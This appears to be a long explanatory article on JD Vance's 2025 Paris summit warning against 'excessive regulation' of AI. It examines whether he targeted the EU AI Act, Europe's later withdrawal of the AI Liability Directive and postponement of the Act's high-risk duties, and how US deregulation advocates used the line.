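# JD Vance's warning that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry"

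## What did Vance say in Paris, and was he attacking the EU AI Act?

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after becoming US Vice President, JD Vance gave his first major policy speech in office to heads of government and technology executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Less than two minutes in, he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry just as ...". Many news reports treated that sentence as a rebuke to Europe, and at least one said he was criticising the EU AI Act. Vance never mentioned the Act, so whether he was attacking it depends on the rest of the speech and on what European law required of AI companies that February.

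### The summit and the laws in the background

The Paris meeting was the third in a series. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It limited attendance to 29 governments and a handful of companies, and the main subject was catastrophic risk. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024. For the Paris meeting, France replaced "safety" with "action" in the title, and more than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries. Investment, jobs and energy took up much of the programme. President Emmanuel Macron and the Indian Prime Minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the meeting. Vance told the hall that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about "AI opportunity".

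Washington had moved faster to loosen its AI policy. Soon after his inauguration in January, President Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safeguards, according to The Hill's *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit*. He then signed an order to roll back policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation". By the time of the summit, the White House was asking the public for ideas for an AI action plan.

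The summit also produced a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, a non-binding pledge to make AI safe, transparent and widely accessible. Sixty participants signed it, according to Duball's *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit*, an account for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said it declined because the text did too little on global governance and national security. Vance did not mention the statement in his speech.

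Three EU laws matter for understanding the speech, but only the AI Act is specifically about AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that it is essentially a product safety law, with stricter duties for systems that pose greater risks. It bans a few uses, including harmful manipulation, scoring people on their social behaviour, and emotion recognition at work or in schools. High-risk systems are allowed, and are either AI tools for sensitive tasks such as hiring or AI built into regulated products such as cars and medical devices. Before selling them, their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and provide for human oversight. Disclosure rules apply to chatbots and AI-generated media. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind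 ChatGPT, must document them, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Models that pose a "systemic risk" also require extra testing and incident reporting. Fines run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the rules apply to any company that offers AI in Europe, wherever it is based.

Very little of this applied on the day Vance spoke. The bans had taken effect nine days earlier, on 2 February, together with the Act's definition of an AI system and a duty on companies to see that their staff understand the AI they work with. The announcement, European Commission's *First rules of the Artificial Intelligence Act are now applicable* (2025), played down the bans as covering "a very limited number" of uses. Under the original timetable, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the relevant clause, the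 rules for general-purpose models and the chapter on penalties would follow in August 2025, most high-risk duties in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2027. So in February 2025 regulators could not yet fine anyone under the Act, even for breaking a ban. (The EU has since moved the high-risk dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows.)

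The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes online platforms answerable for how they handle illegal and harmful content, with fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's yearly global sales. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* reports that in July 2024 the EU found X, the platform owned by Trump's ally Elon Musk, in breach of the DSA's transparency rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to have a legal ground for using personal data and gives people the right to see their data and, in many cases, to have it deleted. Both laws affect AI companies, since they train on personal data and some of them run large platforms, but neither law is specifically about AI.

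### The argument of the speech

Vance organised his remarks around four points about what the new administration believed or would do. The first was that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and the United States the "partner of choice" for other countries. The second was that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry". The third was that AI must stay free from "ideological bias" and out of the hands of censors, and the fourth was that the administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path".

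Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) and Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) give the same wording for Vance's warning about "excessive regulation", except that only the second preserves a stumble over the word "AI". They differ slightly on what came next. Vance promised to encourage "pro-growth policies" in one transcript and "pro-growth AI policies" in the other. He then spoke of a "deregulatory flavor" making its way into the conference's conversations. Roll Call has "I like to see", which would be praise for speakers he had already heard, while Boston Global Forum has "I'd like to see", a wish. CBS and The Hill also reported it as a wish.

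Vance began arguing against restrictions before he warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". In the sentence that leads into his four points, he said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", meaning companies that already hold a strong position in the market, and would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He didn't explain there how restrictions would help incumbents, but his later remarks on the GDPR do so by pointing out that compliance costs a large company can absorb may be more than a start-up can pay.

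Vance then said the US lead in AI was "no accident", because "an open regulatory environment" had encouraged people to experiment and invest. The only figure he gave was a forecast that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, over half of it in the United States. That is evidence of a lead but not of its cause, and Vance offered nothing to separate the effect of light regulation from that of the other advantages he listed, such as chip design and leading algorithms. He promised that the administration would not "snuff out the startups and the grad students", that the law would treat "big tech" and "little tech" alike, and that the coming action plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". He said other countries could follow this model "if it makes sense for your nations".

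Vance coupled the invitation with a threat. He said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". American firms "already know what it's like to deal with onerous international rules", he said, citing the DSA and the GDPR. In his account, the DSA had burdened "many of our most productive tech companies" with regulations on taking down content and on "so-called misinformation", while the GDPR left smaller firms with either "endless legal compliance costs" or the risk of massive fines, and some had blocked users in the EU. He also complained that friendly countries were driving reliable power off their grids just when AI needed it, and said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

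About halfway through the speech, Vance repeated his warning more strongly, this time without the "could". He said the world faced a new industrial revolution on a par with the steam engine or Bessemer steel, but "it will never come to pass if ..." from taking the necessary risks. This is the closest he came to explaining how regulation would do the damage. The repetition also shows that the warning was not a passing remark.

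He then asked the audience who was "most aggressively demanding" regulation, and answered that it was very often firms with an incumbent's advantage. When such a firm asks for safety rules, he argued, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the firm. This suspicion is reasonable up to a point, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the speech. Vance complained about the DSA largely on behalf of big American platforms, which are themselves incumbents. At the time, two of the best-placed companies in AI were also asking Europe for less regulation. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had said the week before that the company would not sign the EU's code of practice for advanced models, which he called "unworkable and infeasible", according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,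 who was at the summit, told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more".

Vance qualified his warning at the end of the speech. On a tour in France the day before, he had held a sabre that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, saying they were dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty and prosperity in the right ones, and he argued that holding back would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. This did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", he said, "but focus matters", and the focus now had to be on opportunity. He ranked safety below opportunity but did not dismiss it, and he did not say which safety concerns he would keep.

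The Paris line is vague in the same way. Hardly anyone favours excessive regulation, so the line commits Vance to little unless he says where the excess begins. He never did, though he left some clues. He accepted rules that keep predators away from children online. He promised to protect American chips and AI from theft and to work with allies to close off adversaries' access to them, and he guaranteed that American AI would be free of ideological bias. These positions still give government a good deal to do. He objected to precaution, meaning limits on AI before harm is proven, to the policing of opinion, and to compliance costs that small firms cannot afford.

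### How the line changed in retelling

The first distortion came within hours, when an early Associated Press (AP) story had Vance warning that excessive regulation "will kill the rapidly growing industry". The wording still appears in AP News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025), in a reprint by the Nepalese magazine B360, and in the caption of a TIME video clip, *JD Vance Rails Against 'Excessive' AI Regulation at Paris Summit*. AP put only "excessive regulation" in quotation marks, so it paraphrased Vance loosely rather than misquoting him, but the paraphrase presented as certain what he had said could happen.

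AP's later version restored "could" but replaced Vance's "kill" with the milder "cripple." Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, which Fortune published that morning, wrote that excessive regulation "could cripple" the industry. The same sentence opens the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. Fortune's headline also places "We have to cut red tape and we will" after Vance's warning as if he had said it, but the story correctly attributes the words to Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission.

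A second variant replaces "industry" with "sector". *JD Vance puts Europe, China on notice at AI summit* (2025), a story by the French agency AFP published in Ahram Online, quotes Vance as saying that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative sector". He had said "AI sector" a few words earlier, in the part of the sentence that AFP cut, and someone probably mixed up the two nouns. The meaning hardly changes, but later accounts of the summit have repeated the misquotation.

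Some reports also change the target of Vance's criticism, which is more serious. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025), in the geopolitics publication GZERO Media, ends the quotation at "industry", which loses the point about timing. It then reports that Vance told the assembled leaders that EU regulations, "including the Digital Services Act and AI Act", had been onerous. Vance did say "onerous", but he used it to introduce the DSA and the GDPR, so the report in effect replaces the GDPR with the AI Act. A second AP story, in The Journal (2025), quotes the line correctly but says that Vance "pressed European nations" to step back from excessive regulation, although the sentence he spoke was not addressed to anyone in particular.

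### Was the AI Act the target?

Before Vance spoke, AP News' *JD Vance is delivering a keynote speech at Paris AI summit* was already telling readers to expect a challenge to "Europe's regulatory approach to artificial intelligence" and to its moderation of content on large platforms. Afterwards, Euronews (2025) reported in nearly the same words that the speech had "targeted" both. Perhaps Vance's staff had briefed reporters, in which case the forecast is some evidence of what he meant. Or reporters may have decided beforehand that he would target Europe and interpreted the speech to fit. The published record does not show which.

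The plainest evidence against the narrower claim that Vance was attacking the AI Act is that he named two other EU laws and left that one out, as Duball pointed out at the time. Tact doesn't explain the omission, because Vance was willing to denounce the DSA in front of von der Leyen. The speech doesn't mention the Act's rules on high-risk systems, banned uses or general-purpose models either, and Vance's specific complaints (content takedowns, misinformation, data-protection costs) concern the two laws he named. He also spoke of governments that "are considering" tightening the screws, which is an odd description of a law that had been in force for six months, although its detailed guidance was still in preparation.

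Vance's warning in Paris appears in a list of the administration's own commitments, and the next sentence is a promise about American policy. Trump had just repealed a set of American AI rules and was preparing a plan to replace them, so the warning made sense as domestic policy without any reference to Brussels. The passage on incumbents was also relevant at home, since American companies had been lobbying American politicians over AI rules for years.

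However, the Paris line is about regulation "of the AI sector", and neither the DSA nor the GDPR is specifically an AI law. If Vance had a European law in mind, it must have been the AI Act, which in February 2025 was the world's leading example of a comprehensive AI law and had begun to apply the week before. He also said the world needed international regulatory regimes that foster AI "rather than strangles it", and that "our European friends, in particular" should look on the new frontier with optimism. That passage was only about AI and came well before he mentioned the DSA.

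Vance's use of the word "already" when he attacked the DSA and the GDPR also supports this side. He said American firms "already" knew what onerous foreign rules were like, which makes the two laws examples of what Europe had done to the internet and might now do to AI. If so, the AI Act's absence from the list is less telling than it first looks, because Vance was listing past harms to warn about a future one, and most of the AI Act did not yet apply.

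People who follow the subject closely mostly understood him this way. Duball, in the same article that notes the omission, wrote that the deregulation comments "were pointed directly at the EU". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington that welcomed the speech, called it a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation based on the precautionary principle in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. That target is broader than any one statute, and R Street's description fits the transcript better than the headlines do. Vance was arguing against setting legal duties for a technology before its harms are established, an approach he treated as typically European.

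The AI Act is the fullest expression of that approach, so the warning covers it, and Vance very probably had it in mind. The transcript supports reporting that he criticised European regulation of technology and urged Europe to go easy on AI, but not that he attacked the AI Act or called it onerous. He also gave no sign of whether he objected to the Act's bans already in effect, its high-risk duties then due in 2026, or its rules for general-purpose models, which American companies lead the world in building.

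## How did Europe respond, and did the speech change EU law?

European leaders had begun to promise lighter AI rules before Vance spoke. Hours after his speech, the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and in 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by a year or more. Both decisions were in line with what Vance had urged. But the liability proposal had been in trouble since the previous spring, and the Commission had made simpler rules a priority before the summit opened. No published evidence shows that the speech caused either change, though some influence on the decision to drop the liability proposal is harder to rule out.

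### What European leaders said, and in what order

On 10 February, the day before Vance spoke, Macron promised the summit that Europe would "simplify" and said it had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world", the Gulf Times reported. He wanted to follow the example of Notre-Dame cathedral, which France had rebuilt in record time after a fire with the help of special, simplified rules, for data centres and for bringing products to market.

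Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told Reuters the same day that she agreed with industry that there was "too much overlapping regulation" and promised to cut red tape. She said at the summit that the AI Act's implementation would be "very innovation-friendly", according to Bortoletto's (2025) report for the Brussels news site Eunews, *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence*. The Commission planned to use "omnibus" bills, which amend several laws at once. One was due in late February and two more in the second half of 2025.

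The promises of 10 February came before Vance's speech, so they cannot have been replies to it. American policy may still have influenced them, since Trump's repeal of American safeguards in January had added to the pressure on the EU to relax its own. Brian Chen of Data & Society, an American research non-profit, was already worried that day that the United States and others would push Europe to weaken the AI Act. Companies at the summit were also asking for softer rules, and many Europeans had concluded from the success of the Chinese start-up DeepSeek that they could still compete. On 29 January, the Commission had presented its Competitiveness Compass, an economic plan that emphasised simplification.

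Von der Leyen almost certainly spoke after Vance that morning, so her speech could have been a reply to his. David Sanger of the New York Times, who kept notes that day for the reporters travelling with Vance, recorded in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025* that Vance sat through a brief talk by Macron and a much longer one by Modi, then took the stage at 10:50. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, also writes that Modi spoke moments before Vance. The video archive of the European Commission (2025) lists von der Leyen's speech, which lasted almost twelve minutes, in a slot from 10:30 to 11:10. Because Modi spoke until shortly before 10:50, she would hardly have had time to speak before Vance.

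Even so, she did not really answer him. The official text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), never mentions Vance and is marked "Check against delivery", the usual sign of a speech written in advance. She said the AI Act was meant to give 450 million people one set of safety rules "instead of 27 different national regulations", and that safety was in the interest of business. This is a fair answer to the charge of overregulation, because without the Act a company might face a different AI law in each member state. She then promised to cut red tape, as Virkkunen had done the day before. Most of the speech was about investment, including €50 billion the Commission would add to €150 billion pledged by companies and investors.

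Von der Leyen met Vance that afternoon and praised the "optimism" in his speech. Sanger found her restrained, given her "blistering" statement earlier that day about American steel tariffs. She was evidently willing to confront Washington publicly over trade but chose not to over AI.

Macron came closer to a rebuttal in his closing speech, which he gave after Vance had left the summit. He favoured cutting red tape but argued that AI "needs rules" on a global scale if the public is to trust it, AP News reported.

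Agence Europe's *At AI Summit in Paris, J.D. Vance warns EU against excessive regulation* called the speech "highly biased", but Bortoletto saw "some harmony" between the two sides of the Atlantic, at least on AI. Mark Scott similarly argued in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) that EU leaders had themselves made competition their main focus. That agreement troubled Carla Hustedt of the Mercator Foundation, a German think tank. She told Birchard (2025), in *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure*, that she feared the "anti-regulation narrative" would stop Europe from taking the implementation of its existing laws seriously.

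### Did Vance kill the AI Liability Directive?

The strongest case for an effect on EU law is the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022. The AI Act tries to prevent harm, whereas this proposal was meant to help people who sue after harm has occurred. It covered claims based on fault, in which the injured person must normally prove that the defendant did something wrong and that this caused the damage. Both are hard to prove when only the company can inspect how its AI system works.

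The proposal offered claimants two kinds of help. First, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, even before a lawsuit began, if the claim was plausible. Disclosure had to be necessary and proportionate, with regard for trade secrets. Second, the court could presume part of the chain of causation. If an automated system refused someone a loan, for example, the applicant would still have to prove that the company had breached a duty of care and that the refusal had caused them damage. The court would then presume that the breach had led to the refusal, unless the company proved otherwise. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove. If a loan officer had made the decision after reading the system's advice, the directive might not have applied.

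The Commission decided on 11 February 2025 to withdraw its proposed AI liability directive. An annex to its 2025 work programme listed the withdrawal and gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped*, reported the decision on the regulatory news service MLex just before ten that evening, Paris time, about eleven hours after Vance took the stage. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, reported on the news site Euractiv that the Commission had "added" the directive to its withdrawal list in the "final" version of the programme.

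That wording suggests that an earlier draft did not list the directive, which would be the best evidence that the speech mattered. But a late addition could equally have come from an argument inside the Commission in the preceding days. Bertuzzi reported that Virkkunen had pushed strongly for the withdrawal, while Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, was "not fully invested" in defending it. This suggests that the dispute lasted longer than an afternoon. Vance also did not mention liability law in his speech.

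National governments had been trying to stop the proposal for months. It needed approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, where those governments vote on EU laws. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) collects written comments that member states submitted in October 2024. France recalled that at a meeting on 17 May most member states had expressed serious reservations about continuing the talks, and it asked again that the talks not resume. It said French courts could already order the disclosure of evidence and presume causation. The Czech government doubted that anyone could judge the need for such rules before there had been any cases. Denmark wanted to limit the rules to high-risk systems. The Netherlands supported the aim but was not convinced that such a complex text would achieve it.

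Some of the criticism was nearly the opposite of Vance's. Belgium complained that the system was too complicated for victims relative to what they would gain, and Latvia warned that victims could still find fault very difficult to prove. A few governments were friendlier. Croatia accepted the presumption of causation, and Lithuania was willing to keep a simpler version. At a further meeting on 11 November, a large share of member states said they saw no added value in the directive, with France, Italy and Denmark "particularly vocal in trying to kill the file", according to *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024). That was three months before the Paris speech, so "no foreseeable agreement" accurately described the Council and was not just an excuse.

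The proposal was still under consideration before the withdrawal, however. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee held a hearing on it on 30 January, less than two weeks before the withdrawal. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in Parliament, planned to publish a draft report in June and hold a final vote in February 2026. He called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" in an interview with Euronews.

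Voss blamed companies, telling the IAPP that "Big Tech firms are terrified" of being held accountable for harm and that the Commission had "caved" to their lobbyists. The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, welcomed the decision. That shows the industry wanted the proposal gone, but not that its lobbying decided the matter. Voss's explanation is also an alternative to the one in Euractiv's headline, since companies had been pressing for simpler rules well before Vance came to Paris.

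The Commission denied that it had dropped the AI liability rules under pressure from the Trump administration. Virkkunen told the Financial Times on 14 February that the aim was to boost competitiveness by cutting bureaucracy, according to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*, a repost of a news report. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that four days later a Commission official told members of the European Parliament that the main reason was difficulties with the proposal. In April, Euronews reported, Virkkunen gave the Legal Affairs Committee another reason: the directive would not have produced a uniform law, because each country writes its own version of a directive's rules. The three explanations are compatible, but shifting between them did not help her credibility, and Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen evasive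 in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs* describes a difficult session. The Commission's denial proves little, because it would hardly have admitted to giving in.

The withdrawal also conflicted with von der Leyen's argument for uniform rules. That same day, she had defended the AI Act because it replaced 27 sets of rules with one. Dropping the directive left claims over AI to 27 systems of national law, as Nannini complains in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and does not require proof of fault, but it is limited to injury, damage to property and loss of data, so the rejected loan applicant could not use it to recover a purely financial loss.

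Later events are better evidence than the denial. The day after the announcement, Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that the Parliament and the Council could keep the proposal alive by making clear that they still wanted to work on it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *We'll keep AI Liability Directive alive if legislators ask, EU Commission says*). Members of the Parliament were divided. Marc Angel and Kim van Sparrentak argued for common liability rules (Digital Watch, *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations*), while Andreas Schwab, from Voss's own political group, wanted to see first how the AI Act worked. In May the Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked for it to be rejected. The Commission didn't formally withdraw it until October 2025, so Europe's governments had almost eight months to ask for it back if Vance had frightened the Commission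 into dropping a law they wanted.

Cristina Frattone reached a similar judgement in *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog. She accepted that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but thought the proposal already had poor prospects before the summit. The speech may have affected the timing of the announcement or helped Virkkunen win the argument, but it is very unlikely to have stopped a proposal that would otherwise have become law.

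### The postponement of the AI Act

The AI Act did not change until 2026. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, nine months after the speech, as part of a wider package on digital law. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026. The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force as Regulation 2026/1744 on 27 July, six days before most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun to apply.

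The Omnibus postponed those duties by sixteen months for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and by a year for AI built into regulated products. It left other parts of the timetable unchanged.

| Rule in the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
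| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main practical reason for the delay was that companies and regulators were not ready. The Act's high-risk duties are broad, and technical standards are supposed to turn instructions such as "manage risks" into steps an engineer can follow. According to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, the EU moved the deadlines so that standards, official guidelines and national authorities would be in place before enforcement began. The Parliament also said it wanted to prevent legal uncertainty. But the law had an economic purpose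 too. Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) lists boosting innovation among its aims, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds reducing the regulatory burden. Late standards explain why the EU needed to address the August 2026 deadline, but they don't fully explain why it also removed overlapping rules for machinery and eased requirements for some growing companies.

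In other respects the Omnibus made the Act stricter. It banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. These bans took effect this month, and companies that break them risk the Act's highest fines, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The law also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a general pause in regulation.

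The compromise did not fully satisfy either camp that had formed in February 2025. Hustedt had wanted Europe to enforce its existing laws, but the postponement means that people whom AI systems screen for jobs or credit will wait until the end of 2027 for the Act's main protections. The technology companies' association had asked the Commission to concentrate on simplifying existing rules and to justify any new ones. It got some simplification, but the Act's basic structure survived and the list of banned uses grew. Support in the Parliament was broad but hardly enthusiastic, with more than a quarter of the members who took part in the vote abstaining.

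There is little reason to credit Vance with the postponement. At the Paris summit, Virkkunen was already promising omnibus bills for the second half of 2025, and the missing standards would have been a problem whatever Vance said. But the promise of simplification didn't commit the Commission to postponing the high-risk duties, and between the speech and the proposal the EU had good reason to avoid quarrels with Washington. Birchard reported that some people in Brussels privately thought that accommodating big technology companies might win favour with the Trump administration during the tariff dispute. Such pressure is plausible, but it would have come from American trade policy as a whole rather than from Vance's speech.

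The choice of rules to postpone also counts against the idea that the EU was trying to please Vance. The duties for general-purpose models fall most heavily on the American companies that lead the field. Virkkunen did make a concession to those companies three days after the speech, when she said that the code of practice for such models would not add to the reporting requirements in existing AI rules. But the duties began to apply as scheduled in August 2025, and the Omnibus instead postponed the rules for hiring software and medical devices.

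## How has the warning been used in later debates over deregulation?

American supporters of light regulation immediately used Vance's Paris warning to argue against European rules, and then against AI laws in US states. The two main federal policy documents of 2025 did not quote it, although one used another sentence from the speech. In 2026 the Trump administration began to hold back AI models itself, which is hard to reconcile with the warning. Vance still distrusts companies that ask for rules, but he now also says he wants to "regulate smartly".

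### Who quoted the line

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute quoted the sentence in full on the day of the speech and used it to criticize European regulation. He argued that layers of restrictive policy, including "a complicated new AI act", had discouraged innovation and investment across the continent. He also warned that if such rules held back American companies, autocratic governments would fill the gap. This added a geopolitical argument to Vance's sentence, which is about the survival of an industry rather than competition with China.

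Others paraphrased the warning. The next day, Hodges (2025) wrote in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* that progress in AI "requires resisting the impulse to overregulate" and that too much aversion to risk "stifles innovation". Hodges ran the technology policy centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. His version is milder than Vance's, because an industry can survive being stifled. He also included Vance's assurance that safety concerns would not "go out the window", which Thierer left out.

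By July 2025, the R Street Institute was using Vance's warning to argue against AI regulation by American states. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* listed the warning among the statements that led to the administration's new AI plan, then urged Congress to consider preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. A second R Street article that week, *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*, more directly attributed the "excessive regulation" to Democratic lawmakers in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois. Those four states were considering more than 240 AI bills, about a quarter of all those pending in the country. The article said that a survey of state proposals in 2024 had found 57 different definitions of AI or automated decision systems, and that small companies would struggle with contradictory demands.

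The best evidence in that article comes from Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, who signed one of the laws in question, his state's 2024 AI act. When he signed it, he said it would "create a complex compliance regime" and asked Congress to override it with a single federal approach. He later endorsed a federal moratorium. His statements support the complaint about compliance costs, but they don't show that such costs could kill an industry.

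Journalists also quoted the line as background, as in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*. No prominent opponent appears to have quoted it in order to rebut it. The free-market Cato Institute criticized the speech because it saw Vance as wanting too much government control. In its podcast *The White House’s Confused & Chilling Message on AI Regulation*, Matt Mittelsteadt discussed Vance's demands on future American AI systems as a threat to free speech and trade.

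### The ten-year moratorium

The largest attempt to put the warning into practice was a provision in the "One Big Beautiful Bill", the Republican budget bill of 2025. The House of Representatives passed a version that would have overridden nearly all state and local laws on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems" for ten years. The Senate's version would instead have restricted federal broadband funding for states that did not comply. Cochrane (2025), in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, objected that neither chamber offered federal safeguards to replace the state laws.

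Omitting a federal replacement was unusual. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that Congress had not typically overridden state laws on earlier technologies without one. R Street cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as precedents, but added that Congress had replaced the state rules with a national framework. These examples support a federal AI law better than they support a ten-year gap without one.

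Like Hodges, Cochrane worked at Heritage and admired the Paris speech, but he used it to argue against the moratorium. He quoted the passage in which Vance rejected the idea that AI is "a purely disruptive technology" that would automate jobs away, and called for policies that would bring workers higher wages and better benefits. Cochrane thought the states were already doing this kind of work. Tennessee had protected musicians from AI clones of their voices, and Utah required companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with generative AI.

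Cochrane also thought the term "automated decision systems" was broad enough to cover the feeds of TikTok and Instagram. If so, the moratorium could have blocked laws in at least twelve states that require parental consent or age checks on social media. He opposed heavy regulation himself and complained of "European-style" rules in California and Colorado, but he wanted Congress to target only laws of that type. Both camps could cite the speech because Vance had promised to protect workers as well as innovators and had not explained what should happen when the two aims conflict.

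Vance did not campaign for the moratorium. On 7 June 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that he did not expect it to survive in the final bill and that he could "kind of go both ways". He leaned towards it because he did not want "California's progressive regulations to control artificial intelligence", according to the transcript excerpt in Media Matters' *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). His position was lukewarm for someone who had warned four months earlier that regulation could kill the industry, since the moratorium was the most direct remedy before Congress. His objection had also shifted from the amount of regulation, which he criticised in Paris, to the politics of the state writing it.

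The proposed moratorium on state AI laws had little support, even among Republicans. IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium* reports that Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for it, admitted that House lawmakers had done too little to prepare colleagues for the measure. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the House provision, and seventeen Republican governors also objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, said it could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

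There is no known example of a lawmaker or lobbyist quoting the Paris line during the fight over the moratorium, though someone may well have done so in the many hearings, floor debates and lobbying papers. The line was plainly not central to the public case for the moratorium, which rested on concerns about the "patchwork" of state laws and competition with China.

### The AI Action Plan and the order against state laws

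The clearest case of officials using the speech is the White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, three weeks after the Senate vote. Its introduction, reprinted with comments in the Center for a New American Security's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), names Vance and quotes his claim that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. It does not quote the warning itself. A later passage, which does not mention Vance, comes close to paraphrasing the warning, with the same metaphor and point about timing: AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

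The plan also makes Vance sound more moderate. He had said that "to restrict its development now" would have these effects, which on its face covers any restriction. The plan attributes them to restricting development "with onerous regulation", a narrower claim that is easier to defend.

The plan told federal agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related money, and to limit funding where the state's rules might make it less effective. It also ordered a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had begun under Biden. Vivek Chilukuri, a CNAS commentator, thought the administration was trying to use funding to achieve an effect similar to the failed moratorium's. He wrote that how far this would deter states depended on how broadly officials interpreted "AI-related". Yet the plan also promised not to interfere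 with "prudent" state laws, and it added a requirement that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". R Street, which welcomed the plan, called such provisions unnecessary regulation.

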